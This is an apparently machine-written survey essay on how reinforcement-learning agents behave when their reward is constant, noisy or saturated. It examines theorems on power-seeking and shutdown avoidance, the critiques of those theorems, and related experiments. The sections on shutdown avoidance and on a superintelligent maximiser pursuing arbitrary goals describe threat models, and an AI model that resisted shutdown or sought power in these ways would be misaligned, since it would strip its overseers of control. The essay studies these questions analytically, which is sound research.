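# What trained agents do when their reward carries no information

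## When a reward carries no information, and three things an agent might then do

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a conversation. It receives a number called the reward and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. Researchers have used these methods to train game-playing programs and robot controllers, and now also use them in training large language models.

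All of this depends on the reward being higher for some outcomes than for others, but sometimes it isn't. A designer may set the reward to zero, a bug may replace it with random numbers, or the task may be so hard that every attempt fails. What the agent does then matters in practice to anyone who trains such systems. It also matters in theory, because a well-known argument holds that agents with almost any goal will tend to stay running and keep their options open, and this may or may not extend to an agent whose reward sets no goal. Such an agent might do nothing, wander at random, or still protect its existence and its options.

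### Rewards, returns and the policy-gradient update

A state is the situation the agent is in, an action is something it can do there, and the policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent can tell that one outcome is better than another only from the reward. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning Problem* gives an example in which monsters can damage the agent and a repair station can fix it. The agent has no concept of damage. It knows only that there are 250 states and four actions, which state it is in, and what reward it just received. It can learn that the repair station is worth a detour only because its rewards are worse when it skips the visit.

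Many tasks come in episodes. An episode ends when the agent enters a terminal state, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a state that leads only back to itself and pays 0 from then on. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones discounted by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

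With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, if it arrives after 15 steps and about 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. One can also interpret the discount as a chance that the game stops at each step, which is one in ten when γ = 0.9.

Most of the experiments that matter here use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network directly. In its simplest form the update after taking action a in state s is

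θ ← θ + η (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

where θ stands for the network's weights, η for a small step size, and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gave to the action. The last term is the direction in which to move the weights so that this action becomes more probable. How far to move, and whether forwards or backwards, depends on G − b: the return that actually followed, minus a baseline b, which is typically an estimate of the return the agent usually gets from that state. This difference estimates the advantage of the action. A better-than-usual action becomes likelier and a worse-than-usual one less likely. If the advantage is zero, the weights stay where they are.

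Policy entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. A policy that always picks the same action has an entropy of 0, and one that splits its probability evenly over three actions has about 1.58 bits. Murphy notes that implementations commonly add a term to the training objective that favours higher entropy, so that the policy stays random enough to keep trying different actions.

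### One junction, five situations

People use "random reward" and "no reward" for at least five different situations, which are easiest to tell apart in a toy example. An agent stands at a junction. At each step it can wait, take the left door, or take the right door. The left door ends the episode, and the right door leads to a room with three exits. Each exit leads to a different chamber, where the agent then stays. So if the agent moves at all, there are four possible outcomes: the episode ends, or the agent stays in one of the three chambers.

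**A drawn reward function.** Someone draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the four places, once, and keeps it fixed as that place's reward. The ended episode gets a number too, and is treated as if it gives that reward forever. The usual convention is a reward of 0, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses this setup. A competent agent now has a goal, though an arbitrary one, which is to reach the place with the highest number. Since three of the four places lie behind the right door, going right is the best policy for about three draws in four, provided the discount is close to 1. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) describes a case from real training, in which simulated robots had the reward R = v·s, where s is the robot's state and v is a direction picked at random and then kept fixed.

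**A noise reward.** At every step, a coin toss gives the agent +1 for heads or −1 for tails, whatever it did. If the agent goes left and the coin lands heads, its advantage is positive and the update makes left more probable. But the reward didn't depend on the door, and the next toss is as likely to push the probability the other way. For language-model training, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the equivalent as giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently of both the prompt and the answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) is a recent example of training models on such random rewards.

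A **constant reward** is the same at every step, say 0. In *PC-PG* (2020), an agent trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, explored a maze under this reward. The gradient was zero, and the share of the maze that the agent visited stayed roughly level over 10 million steps.

**A saturated reward.** The reward rule distinguishes good outcomes from bad, but every attempt scores the same. Suppose one chamber holds a prize in a locked box, and the agent never opens the box. It scores 0 each time, so the learning algorithm receives the same rewards as it would if the reward were constant. This happens often in language-model training because a popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one prompt and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. When all the answers fail,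 or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal. Unlike with a constant reward, one attempt that scores differently, such as a lucky success, restores the signal.

That rescue can also do harm. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a coding model trained on a task with almost no reachable successes. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 training steps, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens (word fragments) when the task required multi-line edits. So training can go quite differently when nearly every attempt scores the same than when every attempt does.

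Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran language models in a loop with the message "You have no external task and can do what you want". Nobody computes a reward in this set-up, and the models' weights don't change. If we described the junction to one of these models and told it to do what it wanted, it might well pick a door, and the reasons would come from its earlier training, which included plenty of informative feedback.

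A missing instruction is therefore very different from a missing reward. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through recorded tasks and explicitly allowed the models to ask what was wanted. In a simulated household, GPT-5.6-Sol still had its surroundings and habits to go on, and it kept acting in 81.3% of its responses. The rate was 99.7% where the history suggested an obvious next step and 28.9% where a real choice was still open.

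Of the five, only the drawn reward function ranks the places by itself and so sets a goal. A saturated reward contains a ranking, but the agent never sees it. A constant reward can still create a preference, because the reward is normally 0 after an episode ends. A constant +1 per step gives long episodes a higher total than short ones, and a constant −1 makes the left door attractive. Noise with a nonzero average has the same effect. The preference then comes from how the environment treats endings, since the reward is the same everywhere on average.

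*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two robots to illustrate the difference between behaving randomly and competently pursuing a random objective. The first is a humanoid robot whose joints are controlled by an untrained, randomly initialised network. It will fall over and lie there. The second is superintelligent and maximises the output of a randomly initialised network that maps camera images to reward. Marklund and colleagues expect it to do everything in its power to reach whatever scenes score highly, which may look nothing like the world as we know it.

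### How to tell inaction, wandering and option-keeping apart

Inaction is a high rate of null actions or of the same action repeated, and the simplest way to detect it is to count those actions. *PokeRL* (2026), a project that trained agents to play the video game Pokémon Red, found policies that pressed one button repeatedly, opened menus or pressed nothing. The entropy of the logged actions was 1.21 bits, and it rose to 1.82 bits after the project added penalties for repetition. The reward in that project was informative, so a stuck agent does not by itself show that the reward carries no information.

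Counting null actions is also not enough when agents can look busy. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, placed ten language models in folders of public-service records with open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want." They called a run idle if the agent wrote no file and kept going until it hit the limit on turns or time. By that definition, 80.3% of the open-ended runs were idle. But across all runs, including those with a set task, the agents used 27.3% of their turns to reread files. I would count this rereading as inaction, so the definition needs to include repetition.

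Wandering means behaving like a policy that chooses uniformly at random among the available actions. Many researchers expect it by default. In *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence of Rewards*, Machado and Bowling (2016) wrote that without reward feedback an agent's behaviour is "typically random, often dithering aimlessly". To check whether an agent is wandering, one can compare where it goes and how long it lasts with the results of a uniformly random agent in the same environment. An untrained network is not a reliable substitute for the random agent because random weights can produce behaviour that looks much more like inaction than like a random walk, as the robot on the floor shows.

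A power-seeking regularity is a tendency, shared across many goals, to stay active and reach states that leave more outcomes possible. Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as relative, so an agent that chooses to "live and keep some options open" seeks more power than one that dies and keeps none. They measure a state's options with a quantity called POWER. In an experiment, the evidence for this tendency would be that agents survive or keep their options open more than the random baseline does.

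The baseline matters because a random walker also goes through doors, and how long it survives depends on the environment. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) tested an agent that had to find food on a grid before its battery ran down. An agent picking uniformly among the five actions could not survive beyond 25 steps. Surviving at the junction is much easier. The table gives the results there for four ways of choosing, each run long enough to show its outcome.

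| How the agent chooses | Avoids the left door | Enters the room |
|---|---|---|
| Picks afresh at random at every step | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Picks one action at random, then repeats it for ever | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Follows the best policy for a drawn reward function | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Always waits | all runs | none |

An agent that survives half the time has done no better than chance. A batch of agents that each learned to repeat one arbitrary action would survive in two thirds of runs, which beats the random walker even though none of them is pursuing a goal. An agent that always waits survives every time, and it keeps every option open in the sense that it could still go anywhere. A survival rate therefore needs to be reported with action counts and some measure of whether the agent moves towards places with more exits. It also needs to cover many independent training runs, because a single agent that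 always picks the right door looks exactly like one that values the room.

The frozen agents and the goal-directed ones differ in a way that *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) formalises. One can sample a policy uniformly from all possible policies, or sample a reward function and then find an optimal policy for it. The two procedures give different distributions of behaviour because some policies are optimal for many more reward functions than others.

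Even survival well above every baseline would not show a drive for power in the everyday sense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a similar example, with two rooms and a shutdown state, in which merely surviving counts as power-seeking relative to dying. An argument that the agent threatens people needs the further premise that it would regard disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent its own shutdown, and walking into a room with three exits is no evidence for that.

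Three kinds of evidence bear on which behaviour to expect. Proofs are the most general, but the best-known ones concern optimal policies under reward functions drawn from a distribution, and Turner and colleagues leave the extension to learned policies for future work. Controlled training experiments change only the reward while keeping the agent and environment fixed, so they come closest to answering the question directly, though usually in small worlds such as mazes. The third kind is observations of language-model agents without tasks. Szeider ran six models three times each and found that some built projects, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and some philosophised about their own nature, with several models following the same pattern in every run. Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect the models' training data and architecture, so they are evidence about habits acquired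 in training and only very indirect evidence about the effects of a reward that carries no information.

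## What the power-seeking theorems prove about randomly drawn rewards

The best-known proofs about option-keeping start from an environment without a reward function, which Turner and colleagues describe as a Markov decision process with the reward removed. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. The theorems concern how often, across different reward functions, the best policy in this environment keeps the agent running and its options open.

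### POWER and three worked values

If we start a policy from some state and add up its visits to each state, discounting later visits by a factor of γ per step, we get a list with one number per state. To get the policy's return, we multiply each number by that state's reward and add the results. The lists available from a state are therefore, in effect, the agent's options there. A terminal state has only one list, because every policy stays there.

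Options are worth something only if one turns out better than another, and that depends on the reward. Turner and colleagues therefore average over a distribution of reward functions. For each function R they take the highest return obtainable from state s, written V*(s, γ). They subtract R(s), since the agent is already in s and can do nothing about that reward. They also multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, because the total would otherwise tend to grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

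POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions. In the worked example, each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

In a terminal state, the agent receives the same reward for ever and cannot change it, so the state's POWER is the average of one uniform draw, 1/2. In a state where the agent can either stay for good or move to a neighbour and stay there for good, it picks the state with the higher reward. The higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the POWER is 2/3.

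The third state lies in between. The agent can stay at home for good, but a visit to the neighbour lasts only one step, after which it has to come back. If home drew the higher number, it stays. If the neighbour did, it alternates. Either way it collects the higher of the two rewards on odd-numbered steps (2/3 on average) and the home reward on even-numbered ones (1/2 on average). Each even step counts γ times as much as the odd step before it, so the weighted average is

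(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which is about 0.588 at γ = 0.9.

At the junction with two doors, the same calculation gives a POWER of 3/4 for the room with three exits (the average of the highest of three draws) and 1/2 for the ended episode. A room with n exits has a POWER of n/(n + 1), so each additional exit adds less than the one before. The second adds 1/6, and the eleventh adds less than 0.01.

These results assume an agent that can use its options. Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER for limited agents, which replaces the best policy with the one the agent would actually follow under each reward function. Their example has five final states, two of which are practically impossible to find because only one action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ leads to each. An agent that knows the whole map gets the highest of five reward draws, and one that knows only the three easy states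 gets the highest of three. An agent that acts uniformly at random, whatever the reward, gets the mean of a single draw. By this measure, extra options don't benefit an agent whose behaviour doesn't depend on the reward.

### The symmetry argument

The values above depend on the uniform distribution. Under a distribution where only the terminal state gives reward, that state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by counting permutations. Permuting a reward function reassigns its values among the states, and the set of all its permutations is its orbit.

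Suppose that swapping certain pairs of state names matches everything the agent could do from state A with something it could do from state B. If a reward function gives A more POWER than B, then swapping its rewards in the same way produces one that gives B more POWER than A. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so in every orbit at least as many reward functions give B more POWER as give A more. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that B cannot lose. "Most" in their theorems means only this, so an even split also counts as "most".

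The theorems include a similar result for actions. If going right offers a relabelled copy of everything that going left offers, and the agent has no other way to reach either side, then going right is optimal for at least as many members of each orbit as going left is. The conditions are easier to meet for agents that maximise average reward per step, with no discounting, because only the places where the agent can end up matter. A terminal state counts as one such place. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks left into a ghost reaches one "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. So most reward functions over the game's states make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

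An optimal agent keeps its options open only for as long as it needs them. At the junction, an agent with a drawn reward function goes through the right door, walks to the best chamber, and stays there for ever, with its POWER back down to 1/2. Turner and colleagues make a related point about a robot that idles in the middle of a room. Their result implies that optimal robots tend not to settle on that spot, but they can still settle on another, so a motionless agent is not a counterexample.

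A state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one state gives access to three final states and has a POWER of 3/4, while another gives access to only two and has a POWER of 2/3. With uniform rewards, heading for the more powerful state is optimal in only a third of draws, because it is a detour for most goals.

### Retargetability: dropping the assumption of optimality

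Trained agents are rarely optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies applies to few of them. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with a weaker property. In their first example, Pac-Man can die at once, end with a cherry, or end with an apple. They assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in every possible order, and the agent chooses the outcome with the highest utility.

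| Death | Cherry | Apple | Chosen outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six orders favour survival. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's turns each order that favours death into one that favours survival, and swapping it with the apple's instead gives a different order that favours survival.

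A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some permutation of its parameters turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. If n different permutations do this, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then among all the permutations of any given setting, at least n times as many favour the second set as the first. The procedure need not maximise anything. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1.

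Turner and Tadepalli also include a random chooser, which ignores the utilities and picks each of the three outcomes with equal probability. It survives two times in three. The chooser picks a random *final outcome* and then competently brings it about, so its survival rate doesn't prove that random behaviour keeps options open. They liken the distinction to driving to a random destination versus turning the steering wheel at random. At the junction, an agent that picks one of the four final places at random enters the room in 3/4 of runs, against 1/2 for the random walker.

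The two kinds of randomness can even favour opposite results. Suppose four of an agent's five possible first moves are fatal. A procedure that one can retarget among moves will tend to kill the agent, while one that can be retargeted among final outcomes will tend to make the safe move, because nearly all the outcomes can be reached only through it. An untrained policy that produces noisy actions is much closer to the first procedure, so in a dangerous environment one should expect the agent to die.

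Turner and Tadepalli's "stubborn" chooser always picks death, whatever the parameters. No permutation changes its choice, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply to it. A chooser that always picked the cherry would satisfy the definition trivially, because no parameter setting would make it favour death. They call the random chooser trivially retargetable for the same reason. So a procedure can meet the definition without responding to the reward at all. In such cases the theorem only restates what the procedure does by default, which one had to know already.

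### Montezuma's Revenge and the agent that cannot leave the room

Turner and Tadepalli also consider a richer example, Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords and other items. Its rewards are so rare that the game was long a standard hard test for reinforcement learning. They ask whether an agent will have left the first room after 1,000 steps.

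Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the player can have more combinations of points, items and places there. If an ideal planner looks for the screen with the highest reward, then in every orbit the reward functions that make it leave the room outnumber those that make it stay by a factor of at least the number of screens outside divided by the number inside, rounded down.

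A trained agent also has to find its way out of the first room. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning method that estimates the return of each action, never does so when trained on rewards for items. Moving the rewards to other rooms does not change this, because a reward in a room the agent never enters cannot affect what it learns. DQN is therefore not retargetable away from the first room, and the theorem implies nothing about whether it will leave. If all the reward lies in other rooms, DQN never receives any, so it faces a saturated reward.

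Turner and Tadepalli then imagine a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms. The agent can get a key in the first room and a sword further on. Each kind of item has a weight, and the final reward is the total weight of the items the agent holds. The agent stays in the first room only if the key has a higher weight than the sword. If the two weights are swapped, it goes for the sword. This argument requires the weights to be positive and all different, which excludes constant weights. With constant weights, they write, inductive bias would keep the agent in the first room. Inductive bias is what a learning algorithm tends to do when its training signal doesn't determine its behavior.

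This remark is the closest any of the theorem papers comes to predicting what an agent does when the reward is the same for every outcome, and the prediction is that the agent stays put. It is only modest evidence, because it is made in passing and no experiment backs it. Equal weights are also not quite a constant reward, since an agent holding a key still scores more than one holding nothing unless the weights are all zero. Still, "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" evidently does not treat its theorem as predicting that an agent will leave the room when there is no difference in reward.

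They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable. Go-Explore, which remembers promising places and returns to them, can probably reach many more combinations of items than DQN, so changes in the reward would redirect it more easily. This argument applies to capable agents with rewards that differ between outcomes. Better exploration lets an agent respond to a wider range of rewards, but it doesn't give the agent anything to respond to when all the rewards are equal.

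### Goals that fit the training data

Another limitation is that nobody trains a useful agent on a randomly drawn reward function. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study agents whose training has already ruled out many goals. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent took the best available actions in the states it visited during training.

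The set can contain goals that nobody intended. In the game CoinRun, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down and the others lead elsewhere. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training. Some of these states are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep coming back to them.

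1. Take any training-compatible goal under which shutting down is best. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward, T, only once.
2. Take a recurrent state with reward R. By going there and returning repeatedly, the agent collects R at least V times, where V is the discounted number of visits. If γ is high enough, V is greater than 1.
3. Since shutdown was best, T must be at least V × R, and so T is larger than R.
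4. Swap the two rewards. The recurrent state now yields at least V × T, which is more than T, while shutdown yields only R. Shutting down is no longer best.
5. The swapped goal is still training-compatible, because neither state appeared in training.

With n suitable recurrent states, every goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour avoiding it. No two shutdown goals share a partner, because each swap can be identified from its result, where the state that received T has the highest reward of the n recurrent states. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown. If n = 9, that is at least 90%.

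The number of states that qualify depends heavily on γ. Suppose the agent can reach a state and then stay there. At γ = 0.9, the state qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away, since V is then at least about 1.09. At γ = 0.5, it qualifies only if it is one step away.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions openly:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random pick from the training-compatible set, with every member equally likely.
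- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot get from the new state to any state it saw in training.

Step 3 also has a small gap. If both rewards are zero, T is not larger than R, and swapping them changes nothing. This hardly matters for typical goals, but it is what happens when the reward is always zero.

For an agent trained on a constant reward, the result depends almost entirely on its first assumption, that the agent has learned a goal. A training signal that never favoured one action over another gives little reason to expect that. If the agent had learned a goal anyway, the compatible goals would be all those that make its habits look optimal, whatever those habits are. Rewards in unvisited states could still be swapped, so the calculation would again give n/(n + 1).

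### Is an advantage the same as a pursuit?

Philosophers have criticised the wider claim these theorems support, the instrumental convergence thesis. In Nick Bostrom's version, certain things, such as survival and resources, help with so many goals that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can help with many goals without agents being likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become one, because trying takes a lot of time and may well fail.

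This is a fair criticism of the informal argument, but it is weaker against the theorems. Turner and colleagues count how often an action is *optimal*, and an optimal policy already accounts for what the agent gives up by choosing that action. Their detour example makes the same point as the billionaire example. But the theorems leave out many real drawbacks, such as the effort of deliberating over a long list of options, which Gallow also mentions.

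Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a random value to every complete way the world could go. An act counts as convergent if Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n available acts. Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires unchanged, and towards choices that bring more choices later. Sia has no general bias towards surviving or gathering resources.

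An agent can lean towards further choices without leaning towards survival. Gallow's example is Russian roulette. Sia can safely end the game or play a round, which carries a one-in-six risk of death and, if Sia survives, leads to the same choice again. Suppose Sia may play up to nine rounds and commits in advance to one of ten possible plans, each equally likely. Only one plan avoids roulette entirely, so Sia will probably play at least one round.

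The best reply is that an agent's first step can be very predictable even though, under Gallow's assumptions, any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better of the pair. Suppose 1,000 plans begin by acquiring some versatile tool and ten do not, and each plan is equally likely to be best of all. Then the best plan begins with the tool about 99% of the time. Gallow's third bias already allows for this effect, but its size in realistic decisions is still disputed, and the bias towards predictable outcomes may counteract it there.

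*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* adds that the theorems do not establish the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. That gap matters much less when the question is only whether an agent avoids an ending.

### Does counting permutations predict anything?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises a more damaging objection to the counting itself. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. By the permutation count, most goals then favour entering Dreamland. If the left door at the junction led to 97 such states, and the agent could stay in any of them, the best number would lie behind that door in 97 draws out of 100. Either adding Dreamland is a remarkably easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or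 a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case their number shouldn't have counted.

A defender of the theorems can accept the second answer without giving them up. If someone draws a separate reward for each of the 97 states, the agent should go to Dreamland, strange as that sounds. If similar states get similar rewards, one should instead draw rewards over the features that distinguish the states, much as Turner and Tadepalli do with keys and swords. But then how often agents seek options depends on how one divides the world into outcomes, which the mathematics of permutations does not determine.

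The same paper argues that permutations are "motivationally inert". Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, two states in one room at 2 each, and two states in another room at 1 each. Most rearrangements of these numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has, so it chooses shutdown. Whether it could easily have had other values is a question about how it got them. Similarly, rearranging the values of someone who helps an old lady across the street could make them a robber, but that doesn't mean it is merely luck that they don't rob her.

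The theorems count permutations of a reward function, and this count seems to predict what an agent will do when its rewards are drawn at random, but not when people train it carefully. If someone assigns independent random numbers to the states and trains a competent agent on them, all the permutations are equally likely, so the count is a forecast. The theorems are most predictive in this artificial setting because it is closest to their assumptions. For carefully trained agents, Turner and colleagues note that designers try to specify good rewards and that some permutations may be more likely than others.

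Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, similarly objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every training-compatible goal is equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if albino snakes never appeared in its training, because what it learned about theft generalises. If all compatible goals were equally likely, training would put no constraint on how an agent acts in new states.

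CoinRun partly answers Thorstad's objection, because its training data left the goal open and the agent generalised in the wrong way. The conclusion also doesn't require all the goals to be equally likely. If each of the nine swapped goals is only a tenth as likely as the goal that favours shutdown, the chance of avoiding shutdown falls from 90% to about 47%, which is still substantial. But Thorstad is right that the headline figure depends on assuming equal likelihood, and modern systems that have learned general concepts give good reason to doubt that assumption.

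Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that doesn't involve randomly drawn goals. Thornley considers an agent that can press a shutdown button, prevent it from being pressed, or leave it alone. Given several conditions on rational choice, the agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably presses it if it has the opposite preference. Thorstad replies that a human request to shut down is itself evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about harm might change its preference on hearing it. One can answer that this only helps if the agent does care about harm. The theorem also assumes that the agent has a preference, so it doesn't apply to an agent that is indifferent between running and stopping.

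Two narrower criticisms concern the thesis more than the mathematics. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that anyone who claims that survival "promotes" a goal must explain what promoting a goal is. The theorems define it in terms of return or utility, though a critic may ask whether that fits real agents. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The theorems about POWER don't assume that it does, because they hold the reward function fixed and give the agent no choice about keeping it.

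### A more favourable analysis, and whom it leaves out

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the convergence thesis without assuming a discounted sum of rewards. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. In the simplest sense, one position in the tree gives more power than another if the agent can achieve everything from it that it could from the other, and something more. What the agent can achieve includes gambles, such as an even chance of two outcomes.

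Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is strictly more likely to choose the position with more power in this sense. If the extra possibilities extend the range in every direction, the agent chooses that position with probability 1. With some idealisation, surviving usually gives an agent more power than dying, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same result as a dead one.

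Gallow has warned that under definitions of this kind, the claim that power is valuable is true but uninteresting, like the claim that free birthday candles are never a disadvantage. Tarsney replies that the results also imply that any agent with a goal will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that extends its range in every direction.

Tarsney is also clear about the argument's limits. Suppose there are four outcomes and two positions. From one position the agent can eliminate any outcome, leaving an equal chance of the other three. From the other it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers to eliminate, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither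 position clearly holds more power, and without knowing which sort of goal is more common, one can't say which position a random agent will choose. Tarsney concludes that convergence may predict little when agents face compromises and rivals, and more when an agent has a realistic chance at nearly absolute power.

Tarsney's definition of a randomly generated goal bears directly on agents without an informative reward, because it gives probability zero to goals that value every outcome equally. Tarsney's reason is that a system with such values has, in effect, no final goals and does not seem to be a genuine agent. Without this condition, the proof that some positions attract every random agent would fail, since an agent that values all outcomes equally gains nothing from having more outcomes to choose from. Tarsney also stipulates that random agents choose at random between options they value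 equally, so an agent with no preferences would choose at random every time.

### What remains when every outcome pays the same

The other theorems do not explicitly exclude this case, but they provide no information about it. If every state, including the terminal state, has the same reward c, the highest return from any state is c/(1 − γ), and POWER equals c everywhere. Every policy is optimal. Permuting the rewards changes nothing, so the orbit has one member, which favors neither of any two states. Turner and colleagues' theorem compares how many orbit members favor each state, and it still holds because both counts are zero.

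Noise gives the same tie for a slightly different reason. The room at the junction was worth 3/4 on average because the rewards stayed fixed, so the agent could find out which chamber was better before settling in one. If the rewards are redrawn after every step, independently of what the agent does, every chamber averages 1/2, so there is no better chamber to find and the junction loses its extra 1/4.

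Each goal that these theorems count is informative, and only the choice of goal is random. We therefore can't predict from the theorems alone whether an agent trained on an empty reward will freeze, wander or stay alive. To predict that, we have to study how the learning algorithm behaves when all options earn the same reward, and test agents trained this way. We also have to consider any extra terms in the algorithm's objective. An entropy bonus, for instance, can by itself make states with many continuations attractive.

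## What the mathematics predicts for constant and noise rewards

An agent that receives a constant reward at every step can often change its total reward by making the episode longer or shorter. A constant reward is therefore neutral only if the agent cannot change how long the episode lasts.

### The arithmetic of a constant reward

If every step pays c and the episode lasts T steps, the return is

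G = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, an episode of 10 steps returns about 9.6 and one of 100 steps about 63.4. The agent should therefore prolong the episode if c is positive and end it if c is negative.

A noise reward has the same average return as a constant reward equal to its mean, so noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 works like a constant reward of 1/2.

| Reward per step | Average return, 10 steps | Average return, 100 steps | Favours |
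|---|---|---|---|
| Constant +1 | 9.6 | 63.4 | long episodes |
| Constant −1 | −9.6 | −63.4 | short episodes |
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 4.8 | 31.7 | long episodes |
| Coin toss, +1 or −1 | 0 | 0 | neither |

The preference for long episodes is easy to learn. With the uniform noise, the return of a 100-step episode has a standard deviation of about 1.9, far below the gap of 27 between the returns of long and short episodes. Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the preference. If half of the episodes under the +1 reward last 10 steps and half last 100, the average return is 36.5, so the long episodes have an advantage of about +27 and the short ones about −27.

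The preference disappears if the training code gives every episode the same length or keeps giving a reward of c forever in the final state, but most training code does neither.

This has caused trouble in imitation learning, where a program learns a reward function from demonstrations and then trains an agent on it. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such programs, includes a three-state world where the agent can either alternate between two states until time runs out or move to the third and end the episode. All rewards are +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A program biased towards long episodes does well on the first version without having learned anything about the task, but does badly on the second.

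*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured the same bias with learned rewards, which varied from state to state but always had the same sign. With positive rewards, the agents failed the task in every environment and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked better where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a third environment, where an agent could also end the episode without succeeding, negative rewards produced shorter episodes but fewer successes than rewards of mixed sign.

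Engineers also use the effect on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), a robot locomotion project, gives a constant positive reward at every time step to discourage behavior that ends episodes early.

An agent can survive without moving much. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) gave simulated agents a reward of 1 for each step alive and 0 after death. One agent controlled a cart with a pole hinged on top, and the episode ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit a border. It kept the pole almost upright, which is the safest position. A four-legged robot trained on the same reward spent long periods hardly moving from its spot, since standing still also earns +1 per step.

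### What decides between tied policies

When every policy has the same expected return, the reward doesn't determine the agent's behaviour. If the reward is exactly 0 and the baseline is correct, the policy-gradient update is zero and the agent keeps the policy given by its initial weights. A network whose last layer starts with very small weights gives all actions nearly equal probabilities, so the agent acts almost at random. A network with large initial outputs may give one action in each state most of the probability, and if its outputs barely change with the input, the agent repeats the same action everywhere.

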